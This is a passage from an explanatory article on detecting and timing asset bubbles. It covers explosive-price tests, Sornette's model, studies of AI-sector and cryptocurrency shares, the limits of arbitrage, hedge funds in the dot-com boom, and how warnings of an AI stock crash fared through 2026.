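| 20 percent | 5 years | 35 percent |
| 30 percent | 3.3 years | 54 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 116 percent |

Only the bubble part of the price grows this fast. If the share's fair value grows 5 percent a year, the whole price rises 7.7 percent in the first year. It is rising 12.8 percent a year after five years and 21.6 percent after ten, because the bubble has become more than half of the price. The tests are designed to detect this accelerating growth, which is called explosive.

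A bubble driven by fashion need not follow this pattern. If buyers misjudge a company's prospects, its shares can stay overpriced for years while rising at an ordinary pace, and a test for acceleration will not detect the bubble.

### How the tests work

Early tests examined a market's whole history at once. In 1988 Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman tested American share prices from 1871 to 1986 and found no sign of explosive growth. George Evans argued in 1991 that their method could not have detected it. He simulated bubbles that repeatedly grew and collapsed, and over a long period the resulting prices looked like a random walk, or even like a series that keeps returning to its average.

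Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, got around this by testing many shorter stretches of data. For each stretch they estimated a regression of this form:

change in y this month = α + β · (y last month) + (effect of recent changes) + error

Here y is the logarithm of the price. If β is zero, the level of the price does not help predict its next change, as in a random walk. If β is negative, the price tends to return to its average. If β is positive, the price rises faster the higher it is. With β at 0.02, for example, a share whose price is 50 percent higher is expected to rise about 0.8 percentage points a month faster.

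The test statistic is the estimated β divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Most economists who run this regression test whether β is below zero, but Phillips and his co-authors used the right tail to test whether it is above zero. A random walk sometimes produces a positive estimate of β by chance, so researchers simulate thousands of random walks and record how large the statistic gets. The 5 percent critical value is the value that only 5 percent of the simulations exceed.

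The 2007 version, here called the forward test, starts every stretch at the first observation. The researcher begins with a minimum number of months, adds one month at a time and keeps the largest statistic. This works well for a single bubble, but a long sample may contain an earlier boom and bust that hides a later one. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) therefore moved the starting point as well as the end point. Most researchers now use this moving-window test, often called PSY after its authors.

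*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 611 months of Nasdaq prices with a minimum window of 50 months. That allows about 158,000 windows, compared with 562 in the forward test. Searching more windows makes a high statistic more likely to occur by chance, so the critical value has to be higher.

For each month, the researcher finds the largest statistic among all the windows that end in that month to date the bubble. The bubble starts in the first month when this statistic exceeds its critical value and ends when it drops back below. Each month's result uses only data available by then, so the test can run in real time.

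On American data from 1871 to 2010, the moving-window test detected the boom before the 1929 crash, the postwar boom of 1954, the months before October 1987 and the dot-com years. The forward test found only two episodes and missed 2007–08. But the moving-window test also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, which are not usually considered bubbles. It did so because a price that falls faster the lower it gets also has a positive β in the regression, so a chart of the price is needed to tell whether an alarm marks a boom or a crash.

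### Four start dates for the dot-com bubble

The Nasdaq boom of the 1990s is the standard test case for these methods, and their estimates of when it began differ by more than four years.

| Test | Start | End | Nasdaq at the start | Low of October 2002 compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward test, adjusted for volatility (*Is There an AI Bubble?*) | April 1995 | September 2000 | About 820 | +36 percent |
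| Forward test (Phillips and colleagues) | June 1995 | August 2001 | About 930 | +20 percent |
| Moving-window test (Chen and colleagues) | November 1999 | March 2000 | 3,336 | −67 percent |
| Moving-window test, after removing the estimated effect of technology (Chen and colleagues) | December 1999 | March 2000 | 4,069 | −73 percent |

Phillips and colleagues pointed out that their start date, June 1995, came eighteen months before Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech, and they thought this gave his remark some empirical content. However, the Nasdaq never fell to its June 1995 level again, even at the bottom of the crash, so it is hard to argue that somebody who bought that month was overpaying. Their end date, August 2001, is not much more useful, since the index had already lost almost two-thirds of its value by then.

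The later alarms are far better. Someone who sold at the end of November 1999 would have missed a further gain of about 50 percent in just over three months, but the index then dropped to a third of its November level. However, the test did not exist at the time, and the researchers who developed it knew how the episode had ended.

The test's result can also change with the sample period. When Chen and colleagues used data from 1975 to 2005, the Nasdaq's statistic of 2.199 was just above the 5 percent critical value of 2.175. When they added the next twenty years, the statistic stayed the same but the critical value rose to 2.239, so the test no longer detected the dot-com bubble at the 5 percent level, though it still did at 10 percent.

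### Sornette's log-periodic model

Didier Sornette, a physicist who founded the Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich, tried to go further and estimate when a bubble is likely to end. His log-periodic power law model relates the price p to x, the time left until a critical date:

log p = A + x^m · [B + C · cos(ω log x − φ)]

The critical date is when the bubble is most likely to end, and A is the logarithm of the price at that moment. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price climbs more steeply as the date approaches. The cosine adds waves that get closer together. If ω is about 9, each wave takes up half the remaining time, so the peaks could come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the critical date.

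The example below leaves out the waves and sets the final price at 100, B at −0.5 and m at 0.5.

| Time left | Price | Growth since the previous row, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49 | |
| 1 year | 61 | 23 percent |
| 6 months | 70 | 34 percent |
| 3 months | 78 | 51 percent |
| None | 100 | 172 percent |

The reasoning resembles that of the rational bubble, except that the chance of a burst rises over time. Buyers then need ever faster growth to compensate for the risk. In the earlier table, the growth they need rises from 20 to 116 percent a year when q goes from 10 to 50 percent. Sornette thinks the risk rises because investors increasingly imitate one another. In the model, a crash need not happen on the critical date, and a bubble may fade without one.

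Sornette and his colleagues have published several forecasts, with mixed results. In January 1999 he and Anders Johansen used a version of the model for falling markets to predict that Japan's Nikkei index would rise about 50 percent in a year. The index rose 37 percent in 1999. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou expected American shares to start a severe decline by early 2003 that would last until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead rose about 30 percent between the end of 2002 and the middle of 2004.

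His best-known success came in July 2009, when his group predicted that the Shanghai market would most likely break between July 17 and 27. The index peaked on August 4 and fell 23 percent by the end of the month. The timing was close, but the fall was not a crash by the 40 percent standard, and by the end of the year the index was above its level on the day of the forecast. Three forecasts are too few to establish a success rate. They are also among the ones people remember, and Fama's complaint is that people remember the successful predictions.

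Critics have mostly focused on the model's fit to price data. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, enough to fit many price charts that rise and fluctuate. James Feigenbaum found in 2001 that the waves in the S&P 500 before the October 1987 crash were no longer statistically significant once he left out the final year of data, but a forecaster needs to detect them before that year. David Brée and Nathan Joseph later fitted the model to eleven large falls in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the fits had values within the ranges that Sornette's group considered typical of a bubble, although the model could have predicted the 2008 fall.

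Wang and Chen add that the results can change with the choice of sample period. Sornette and Vladimir Filimonov made the fitting more stable in 2013 by rewriting the wave so that a computer has to search for three of the numbers instead of four, but the curve can still bend just as freely. Newer versions add measures of media hype and use machine learning to score how bubble-like a share looks. They have to learn from past episodes already labeled as bubbles, so someone still has to decide which episodes count.

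### Tests on AI and cryptocurrency prices

Several research teams have applied explosive-price tests to AI shares. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) and *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (Maghyereh and Awartani, 2025) used the moving-window test. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Abir Sarkar and Martin Wells) adapted the forward test to prices whose volatility changes. Chen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of technology on company profits before testing what was left.

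| Study | Data | Result for the AI years |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Nasdaq and seven large technology companies, January 2017–January 2025 | Explosive after December 2022 in the Nasdaq and six of the seven |
| Maghyereh and Awartani | Daily dividend-price ratios of 12 companies, January 2014–January 2025 | Explosive at some point in 11 of the 12, with Nvidia and Meta still so in 2024 |
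| *Is There an AI Bubble?* | Daily prices of 12 companies and the Nasdaq, up to 2026 | Explosive since 2022 in six of the 12, but not in the Nasdaq |
| Chen and colleagues | Monthly Nasdaq prices, 1975–2025 | Not explosive in 2020–2025, before or after the adjustment |

The first study covers the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. After adjusting each share for movements in the market and its industry, Basele and colleagues detected bubbles after December 2022 in every company except Apple. The longest episodes came earlier, in Nvidia and Microsoft between 2017 and 2021. Estimates of how explosive the prices were showed mild explosiveness in Nvidia and Tesla in those earlier years. Otherwise prices stayed close to a random walk, so "bubble" is a strong word for much of what the study detected. A follow-up a year later, *From Innovation to Speculation*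 (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), still found clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. It warned that people with index funds are less diversified than they think.

Maghyereh and Awartani obtained their highest test statistics for Nvidia (9.06) and Tesla (7.96), against a 1 percent critical value of 3.17. Only Salesforce showed no explosive episode. The episodes fell mainly in 2020–2022 and after 2023, and they were more common when money was easy to raise and investors were optimistic. The S&P 500 had just one episode, lasting 20 days in early 2018, so Maghyereh and Awartani concluded that the AI episodes were specific to the sector. But Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and ServiceNow paid no dividends in those years, so a dividend-price ratio has no clear meaning for them and their results deserve little weight.

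Sarkar and Wells objected that the older tests assume volatility is constant. Suppose a share usually moves 2 percent a day. If its returns followed a bell curve, luck would produce a rise of 6 percent or more, three times the usual move, about once in 740 days. If volatility doubled, luck would produce the same rise about once in 15 days. A test that assumes constant volatility can therefore mistake an increase in volatility for explosive growth in the price.

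Allowing for this removes many alarms. For 2022–2026, the standard forward test classified 11 of the 12 companies as explosive, while the adjusted test flagged only six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and the software company Palantir. For 2018–2020, the count dropped from ten to one, Tesla. The adjustment is an improvement, because a test that flags almost every company in almost every period is little use as a warning. But the adjusted test still missed many bubbles in simulations where one began halfway through the data, catching 64 percent of them, compared with 53 percent for the standard test.

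*Is There an AI Bubble?* gives inconsistent dates for Nvidia's episode, with January to August 2024 in its charts and November 2023 to September 2024 in its discussion of the results. The test recorded a "collapse" at the end only because the price had stopped accelerating. By November 2024, Nvidia's shares traded at $147, higher than at any time during the episode. The method allows one episode per company, so it could not flag Nvidia again when the shares rose further in 2025 and 2026.

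Alphabet, TSMC and Micron entered explosive episodes in September and October 2025 that were still under way when the data ended. Micron's share price then more than tripled in three months in mid-2026, so anyone who sold when the test first flagged the stock missed that rise.

The tests have a somewhat better record with cryptocurrency. Around Bitcoin's peak in December 2017, Shaen Corbet, Brian Lucey and Larisa Yarovaya used the forward test and concluded that Bitcoin was almost certainly in a bubble. Its price fell 84 percent within a year. For the next boom, the adjusted test dates an episode in both Bitcoin and ether to January–June 2021, which agrees closely with other work that allows for volatility. But Bitcoin peaked in November 2021, five months after the episode had supposedly ended, and then crashed.

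### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over the Nasdaq. Basele and colleagues found a bubble after December 2022, while Chen and colleagues found none, even in the version of the test with no adjustment for technology. So the adjustment cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is the length of the sample. With data from 1975, the shortest window that Chen and colleagues allowed was 50 months, so every window ending between 2023 and 2025 included the slump of 2022, when the Nasdaq fell by about a third. A rise that follows a slump looks more like a recovery than an explosion. The standard rule for the shortest window is

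share of the sample = 0.01 + 1.8 / √(number of observations)

For eight years of monthly prices, the rule allows windows as short as 19 months, and some of those would start after the slump. Neither choice is wrong, because detecting a short, violent bubble requires short windows, while keeping false alarms low requires a long history.

The strictness of the test matters as well. Sarkar and Wells tested at the 10 percent level, at which 12 unrelated random walks would produce about one false alarm on average. Six alarms are too many to attribute to chance, but AI shares tend to move together, so the six count as fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. When Sarkar and Wells estimated a 95 percent confidence interval for each company's growth coefficient, only Micron's lay entirely in the explosive range. For most of the others, including Nvidia and Alphabet, the data could not rule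 out a random walk.

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Prices of six companies can be explosive while an index that also contains hundreds of others is not, and tests on single shares are more sensitive to news about one company. The studies also miss most of the steepest part of the boom. The PHLX chip index rose 87 percent between the end of 2025 and October 6, 2026, but three of the four studies use no prices from 2026, and the fourth, *Is There an AI Bubble?*, came out in May. They therefore help little in judging whether chip shares were explosive in the months before the autumn sell-off.

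Wang and Chen proposed combining the methods. They would apply the explosive-price tests to ratios such as price to sales, and add Sornette's model, measures of hype and estimates of how soon chip spending pays for itself. A statistical model would then estimate how well each predicts later falls. Their paper contains no test results, so it cannot settle which of the other studies is right.

### When a fair price looks explosive

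Even if all the studies agreed that AI share prices were explosive, buyers might still have been paying a fair price. Suppose a company has a project that will pay $100 in five years if the technology works. Each year the project has a 20 percent chance of failing and becoming worthless, and investors require an 8 percent annual return. The fair price today is 100 × (0.80 / 1.08)⁵, or about $22.

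| Years until the payment | Fair price if the project has not failed |
|---|---|
| 5 | $22 |
| 4 | $30 |
| 3 | $41 |
| 2 | $55 |
| 1 | $74 |
| 0 | $100 |

The price grows 35 percent a year and may drop to zero at any time, like the rational bubble with the same r and q. If the company also owns an ordinary business whose value grows 5 percent a year, the growth rate of its share price rises over time, as the overpriced share's did. No test that uses only the price can tell the two shares apart before the project pays off or fails.

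Falling required returns can have a similar effect. In the formula P = D/(r − g), with D at $1 and g at 5 percent, lowering r in equal steps from 8 to 7.5, 7 and 6.5 percent raises the fair price from $33 to $40, $50 and $67, with a larger percentage rise at each step. Phillips and colleagues acknowledged in both of their papers that changing discount rates could make prices explosive without any mispricing.

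Chen and colleagues measured how often a new technology alone could make the moving-window test report a bubble. They simulated a market with no bubble in which a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and then matures. Investors anticipate this, so prices climb before dividends do. The test was set to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, but it reported a bubble in 93 percent of the simulations that used prices with the trend removed, and in all of those that used the price-dividend ratio.

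These rates depend on the size and shape of the boom they assumed. In another of their simulations, uncertainty about the technology raised the false-alarm rate from about 10 percent to 29 percent. The difference greatly affects how to interpret an alarm. Suppose a bubble and a fairly priced boom seem equally likely before the test, and the test always detects a real bubble. If it also goes off in 93 percent of fairly priced booms, an alarm raises the probability of a bubble only from 50 to 52 percent. If it goes off in 29 percent of them, the probability rises to 78 percent.

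To separate technology from speculation, Chen and colleagues estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with three measures of technology between 2006 and 2019: investment in information technology, productivity and the number of patents granted. They used this relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025 and tested the gap between actual and predicted prices. The Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the prediction, and the test statistic was −0.275, far below the 10 percent critical value of 1.810. The result held for 121 choices of the estimation period. Four of the seven large companies, including Nvidia, had explosive prices before a similar adjustment, but only Tesla and Apple did afterward.

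The dot-com boom still showed an explosive gap after the same adjustment, but the test statistic of 1.952 only just exceeded the critical value of 1.918, and several other reasonable specifications did not detect the gap. The contrast between the two booms therefore depends on weak evidence from 1999.

The larger problem is that a boom can change the measures meant to explain it. If overpriced shares and easy credit encourage companies to buy too many chips, the purchases count as technology investment and raise the price that the model treats as justified. In the estimated relationship, a 10 percent rise in information technology investment goes with a Nasdaq about 23 percent higher. The figure is about 4 percent when estimated on data from 1975 to 1990, so the relationship is unstable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an explosive gap would be strong evidence of a bubble, but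 finding none cannot rule out one that has already spread into the spending.

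## Why is the end of a bubble so hard to time?

A trader who knows that a share is overpriced still doesn't know when it will fall, and can lose money by betting on the fall. Fama's argument that a bubble should never grow large depends on sophisticated traders stopping it through arbitrage, selling overpriced assets and buying underpriced ones until prices return to fundamental value. In practice, these traders have limited money and impatient clients, and they don't know what the others are about to do.

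### A correct forecast that loses money

Suppose a trader expects a crash, borrows a share and sells it at 100. The price first rises 30 percent to 130, about the average further rise before the crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied. It then falls 40 percent to 78, and the trader buys the share back for a profit of 22, minus the borrowing fee.

Suppose a trader sells a share short at 100 and has to give up after losing 25. The trader buys the share back at 125 and gains nothing from the later fall, despite having correctly forecast the crash.

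| Rise before the peak | Peak | Price after a 40 percent fall | Largest loss on the way | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 0 | +40 |
| 30 percent | 130 | 78 | −30 | +22 |
| 50 percent | 150 | 90 | −50 | +10 |
| 67 percent | 167 | 100 | −67 | 0 |
| 100 percent | 200 | 120 | −100 | −20 |

If the share first rises by more than two-thirds, even a short seller with unlimited patience loses.

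Brokers often force the early exit, because they want collateral in case the short seller cannot afford to buy the share back. The usual American minimum is 50 percent of the sale price at the start and 30 percent of the current share price after that. A trader who puts up 50 has to add cash once the share passes about 115. The trader must have put up 69 in total to hold on at 130, for an eventual profit of 22. The bet also grows as the price rises, since the trader owes a share worth 100 at the start and 130 at the peak.

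A smaller short position is easier to hold. A trader who can bear a loss of 25 could short 0.8 of a share, lose 24 at the peak and finish 17.6 ahead. But that size is right only if the peak is about 130. To withstand a doubling of the price, the same trader could short only a quarter of a share, which would earn 5.5 if the peak turned out to be 130.

### Buying time with put options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. The owner can lose no more than the option's price, so a temporary rise in the share cannot force the owner to abandon the bet, but the option may expire before the share falls.

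Suppose a share trades at 100 and has a volatility of 40 percent a year. Ignoring interest, the standard Black-Scholes formula gives a price of about 8 for a put, the right to sell the share at 100 during the next three months. Suppose the share stays near 100 and then crashes to 60 within a single quarter. A trader who buys a new put every quarter receives 40 from the last one.

| Quarter of the crash | Paid for puts | Received | Result |
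|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 40 | +32 |
| Third | 24 | 40 | +16 |
| Fifth | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Seventh | 56 | 40 | −16 |

Each month of waiting costs about 2.7. Longer puts cost less per month, about 16 in total for one year and 22 for two. But they fix the selling price at 100, so if the share rises to 130 and then falls to 78, they pay only 22. The one-year put makes a profit of 6 if the fall is complete when it expires, and the two-year put breaks even. If the share is still above 100 after a year, the owner of the one-year put loses all 16.

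Puts also get more expensive when prices start to swing, as they often do before a crash. At a volatility of 60 percent, the one-year put costs about 24, more than it would pay in this example.

### When clients take their money back

Most professional arbitrageurs invest other people's money, which weakens their position. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts with a trade that looks almost riskless. Two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader earns DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the exchange demands DM5,000 immediately. A trader who cannot find the cash has to close at a loss, even though the prices must eventually meet.

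Shleifer and Vishny's model adds clients who cannot judge a fund's strategy, so they judge its manager by recent results. In the example below, an asset is worth 1, but noise traders, who trade on moods or mistaken beliefs, have become too pessimistic about it. Specialist funds have invested all their money, 0.2, and the price is still only 0.9. Then the noise traders become even more pessimistic. Shleifer and Vishny work out the last row, and the other two rows follow from their equations.

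| Clients' response to the loss | Funds' money | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace what the funds lost | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 0.171 | 0.771 |
| Withdraw money | 0.164 | 0.764 |

In the last case the funds sell nearly 4 percent of their holdings at 0.764, although anyone who buys at that price and holds is certain to gain 31 percent. Fear of such losses also leads funds to keep some cash back at the start if they think there is more than a 35 percent chance that the price will get worse before it recovers. Their first purchases then do less to correct the price.

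Clients who withdraw after a loss are acting reasonably, because they cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or is bad at the job. Some funds restrict withdrawals, but investors dislike being stuck with a bad manager, and lenders can often demand their money sooner than clients can. Shleifer and Vishny accept that funds can sit out moderate losses, but they expect the problem to be worst when prices are furthest from fundamental value, which is when the funds' trades are most needed. Their example is an underpriced asset, but the argument is at least as strong for an overpriced one, because a losing short position grows as the price rises.

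Arbitrage can fail even without nervous clients. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that the unpredictable moods of noise traders are enough to deter rational investors from betting against a mispriced asset, even when the asset's value is certain. Suppose a share is certainly worth 100 and trades at 110, and a short seller has to close the bet in a year. If the price is equally likely to be 100 or 115 by then, the short seller gains 2.5 on average but loses money half the time. A cautious trader may decline the bet.

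De Long and colleagues found that people who trade on mistaken beliefs, called noise traders, can stay in the market rather than lose their money and leave. They can earn higher average returns than rational investors because they bear more of the risk that their own moods create.

### Why everybody waits

These limits explain why informed traders might not bet against a bubble, but not why they would own the overpriced shares. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) offers an explanation in which professional traders know the price is too high, together have enough money to correct it, and still keep their shares.

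In one model, enthusiastic outsiders keep a share price rising quickly because they believe in a new era. The rise is justified at first, but from some unknown date the price grows faster than the shares' fundamental value. Professional investors notice this one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late. One professional selling alone has no effect on the price, but once enough of them have sold, the outsiders cannot absorb any more shares and the price collapses.

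Each professional therefore compares the gain from staying a little longer with the risk. Suppose the price outgrows fundamental value by 3 percent a month. Let b be the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, and h the chance of a crash in the coming month. Staying gains about 3 percent if nothing happens and loses b if the crash comes, so it pays to stay as long as

h < 0.03 / b

When the overpricing is 10 percent of the price, it pays to stay invested unless the monthly chance of a crash is above 30 percent. When the overpricing is 50 percent of the price, that threshold falls to 6 percent.

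The professionals can estimate h from the fact that the bubble still exists. Suppose they take 24 months to notice, half of them must sell to burst the bubble, and all wait equally long after noticing. A trader who has finished waiting and sees no crash must be in the first half to have noticed. That half takes 12 months to fill, so the chance that it fills in the coming month is about one in 12. The exact figure is

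h = λ / (1 − e^(−λk))

where k is the number of months in which the first half notices, and λ is the monthly chance that a justified rise turns into a bubble. The table sets λ at 1 percent and assumes that fundamental value grows steadily.

| Months for half to notice | Monthly chance of a crash when a trader sells | Wait after noticing | Life of the bubble | Fall in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
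| 12 | 8.8 percent | 2 months | 14 months | 34 percent |
| 18 | 6.1 percent | 5 months | 23 months | 49 percent |
| 24 | 4.7 percent | 10 months | 34 months | 64 percent |

In the bottom row, enough professionals know about the bubble after 24 months to end it, but it lasts another ten months. The more gradually professionals notice, the longer each can wait to sell and the larger the crash. If the outsiders lost faith on their own once overpricing reached 60 percent of the price, the bubble in the bottom row would end then, before half of the professionals had sold.

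The usual argument that such bubbles can't exist works backward. If everybody knows that the price will collapse in December, everybody sells in November, so the collapse comes in November, so everybody sells in October, and so on back to today. Traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model reason the same way, but an earlier crash would also be smaller, so they risk less by staying invested, and the argument stops before it reaches today. They also can't be sure what other traders know. If half of them know about the bubble after 12 months, half know that half know only after 24 months.

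Unexpected news can end a bubble early, even if it has nothing to do with the value of the shares, because it gives everyone a signal to sell at the same time. A date known in advance, such as Friday, April 13, 2001, can't serve as that signal. A sudden price drop can, but if too few professionals respond and the price recovers, traders learn that the bubble is younger than they feared. Those who sold buy back in, and for a while the bubble is less likely to burst than before. A trader waiting for the first sharp drop may therefore see several that don't end the bubble.

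In the model, sales don't affect the price until it collapses, but in reality shares usually fall when big holders sell, which would warn everyone else. Abreu and Brunnermeier expected ordinary price noise to hide the early sellers. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, lists this objection along with the reliance on irrational buyers, and builds a version in which all the traders are rational. A bigger difficulty for AI shares is that the professionals in the original model all come to agree that the price is too high, while real ones may simply believe in the companies they own. Abreu and Brunnermeier think such disagreement would make bubbles last longer, which is plausible, but it also makes it hard to tell a sceptic who is waiting to sell from a believer.

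### Hedge funds in the technology boom

The technology boom of 1998–2000 is the best test of whether sophisticated investors do this. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used the quarterly SEC filings of 53 hedge fund managers. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales, and compared their weight in the managers' shareholdings with their weight in the American market.

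| End of | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16 percent | 14 percent |
| September 1999 | 29 percent | 17 percent |
| March 2000 | 31 percent | 21 percent |

The managers nearly doubled the share of technology stocks in their portfolios just before the last surge, when these stocks gained almost 100 percent between September and February. The filings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also looked at how the funds' returns moved with technology stocks. The funds had used short sales mainly to offset their exposure to the overall market, and were still heavily exposed to technology. Even funds that specialize in short selling did not particularly target technology stocks until after July 1999, and they managed only about 0.3 percent of hedge fund money.

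Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, one of the largest managers, refused to buy into the dot-com boom and sold almost all of Tiger's technology shares in 1999. His results suffered and clients began to leave. In October he raised the notice they had to give before withdrawing money from three months to six, but clients still withdrew about 25 percent of the assets of one of his main funds in the last quarter of the year. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing Tiger.

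Soros Fund Management, whose investments Stanley Druckenmiller ran, had also expected a crash, but in 1999 he said the firm had called the end of the internet bubble too early. In the third quarter it raised the technology weight of its shareholdings from under 20 percent to about 60 percent. It profited from the final surge and attracted new money, but was still heavily invested when prices fell. Druckenmiller, who said "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," resigned in April 2000 after mounting losses.

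Robertson's fate closely matches what Shleifer and Vishny had described three years earlier, and Druckenmiller is a good example of Abreu and Brunnermeier's trader who waits slightly too long. But the Soros funds survived and Tiger's did not, so a manager who looked only at these two cases could reasonably conclude that joining the bubble was safer than fighting it.

### Who got out in time?

Some investors did better than either of them. Technology shares peaked at different times, and Brunnermeier and Nagel found that hedge funds tended to sell each share before it collapsed. On average, hedge fund managers held 0.54 percent of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40 percent at the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling after that. They moved much of the money into other technology shares that were still rising.

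A portfolio that copied the managers' technology holdings at the end of each quarter would have beaten comparable shares by about 4.5 percentage points over the next quarter. The managers showed no such skill with other kinds of shares, which is good evidence that many of them understood the boom and deliberately invested to profit from it. They had reason to be suspicious of the prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that internet share prices implied earnings growth of about 3,000 percent in ten years, even if investors required no return.

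The evidence of good timing covers only 12 quarters, and the 4.5-point advantage over other technology shares is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. These shares lost roughly 20 percent a quarter after their peaks, so a fund that did 4.5 points better would still have lost about 15 percent. The funds' technology weight was highest relative to the market's six months before the Nasdaq peaked, but they still held 31 percent of their portfolios in these shares when it began to fall.

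Selling soon after the peak was easier than selling before it. Institutions sold technology shares heavily after March 2000, while individuals bought. An investor who sold after the Nasdaq had fallen 30 percent would have avoided a further fall of about 69 percent. But the same rule does badly when a fall is temporary. An investor who applied it to the PHLX chip index during its 2024–25 slump would have sold before the index more than doubled.

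Staying out is also difficult. Abreu and Brunnermeier repeat Kindleberger's account that Isaac Newton sold his South Sea shares in 1720 at a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000.

An ordinary investor with no debts and no clients can avoid most of these problems by selling shares and holding cash. The investor may miss a large gain if prices keep rising, but nobody can force them to buy back at the top.

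### Professional positions in 2026

Hedge funds' positions in AI shares look somewhat like those of 2000. In October 2026, as the chip index fell about 16 percent, more funds bet against Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech*. But Nvidia was still the chip stock that the most funds had crowded into as owners. The rise in short bets as prices fell fits the idea that a drop gives others a signal to sell, though monthly figures cannot show which came first.

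Even then, investors had sold short only about 1.2 percent of Nvidia's freely traded shares, worth some $49 billion, and many of those positions were probably hedges against other holdings rather than bets on a fall. *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop* (Hillerberg, 2026) estimates that these short sellers made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to November 10, the most on any American share in at least ten years. They showed no sign of having expected the fall. The number of shares sold short had dropped from 313 million to 304 million in the days before the first reports about Jensen Huang, who resigned two weeks later.

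On November 10, short sellers bought back about 26 million Nvidia shares and took their profits. Those who kept their positions for another two weeks were on course to lose more than $12 billion on the day Nvidia rose over 30 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Short sellers get smoked as Nvidia tallies biggest one-day gain* (2026).

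## How have warnings of an AI crash fared so far?

By December 2026, whether warnings about AI shares looked right depended on which price they were about. On December 4, the Nasdaq Composite was higher than on the day of every warning in the table below, but Nvidia's share price was lower than on the day of every warning since August 2025. Neither result settles whether the warnings were right, because hardly any of them included a date for the fall.

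### Eight warnings and denials

*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on November 5, 2026, 11.9 percent below its October record, so the record was about 27,600. The last three columns show how prices changed after each statement.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Nasdaq that day | Nasdaq, to its October 2026 record | Nasdaq, to December 4, 2026 | Nvidia, to December 4, 2026 |
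|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25, 2024 | Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs | Overbuilding usually ends badly | 17,718 | +56 percent | +37 percent | +10 percent |
| August 2, 2024 | Elliott Management, a hedge fund | Nvidia is in a bubble and AI is overhyped | 16,776 | +65 percent | +44 percent | +29 percent |
| August 14, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Investors are overexcited about AI | 21,711 | +27 percent | +11 percent | −24 percent |
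| October 8, 2025 | Bank of England and IMF | Technology shares are expensive and could fall sharply | 23,043 | +20 percent | +5 percent | −27 percent |
| October 14, 2025 | Bank of America's survey of fund managers | 54 percent say AI shares are in a bubble | 22,522 | +23 percent | +7 percent | −23 percent |
| November 3, 2025 | Michael Burry, investor | Bets against Nvidia and Palantir | 23,835 | +16 percent | +1 percent | −33 percent |
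| November 18, 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | The AI market has "elements of irrationality" | 22,433 | +23 percent | +8 percent | −23 percent |
| November 19, 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Denies that there is a bubble | 22,564 | +22 percent | +7 percent | −26 percent |

Covello gave the most useful advice. He doubted that AI would ever earn back the $1 trillion companies planned to spend, but he also said that bubbles can take a long time to burst and recommended continuing to own AI's infrastructure suppliers. Nvidia's shares rose 22 percent over the next year. Around the start of October 2026, when the company's value peaked at $5.7 trillion, they cost roughly $235, 86 percent more than when he spoke.

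Acting on the official warnings of October 2025 has so far made little difference to investors' returns. Someone who moved from a Nasdaq fund to short-term government debt when they were issued would have earned about 4 percent by December 4, 2026, compared with nearly 6 percent for the fund, including dividends. Most fund managers in Bank of America's survey called AI shares a bubble, yet those surveyed held more shares than they had in months, much like the hedge funds of 1999.

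Denials of a bubble need the same care as the warnings. Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* quotes Huang telling shareholders that from Nvidia's vantage point "we see something very different." He was right about demand, which was his subject: Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled over the next year. But a year after that call, its shares were about a third cheaper. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the boom an "investment super-cycle", a term that doesn't refer to share prices.

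### Why most warnings cannot be scored

Whether Elliott's warning counts as a success or a failure depends on the date chosen to judge it. Nvidia closed at $107 on the day the Financial Times reported the warning. Eight months later, during the sell-off over American tariffs, the shares were 12 percent below that price and Elliott looked right. They were 62 percent above it a year after the report, and 29 percent above it in December 2026.

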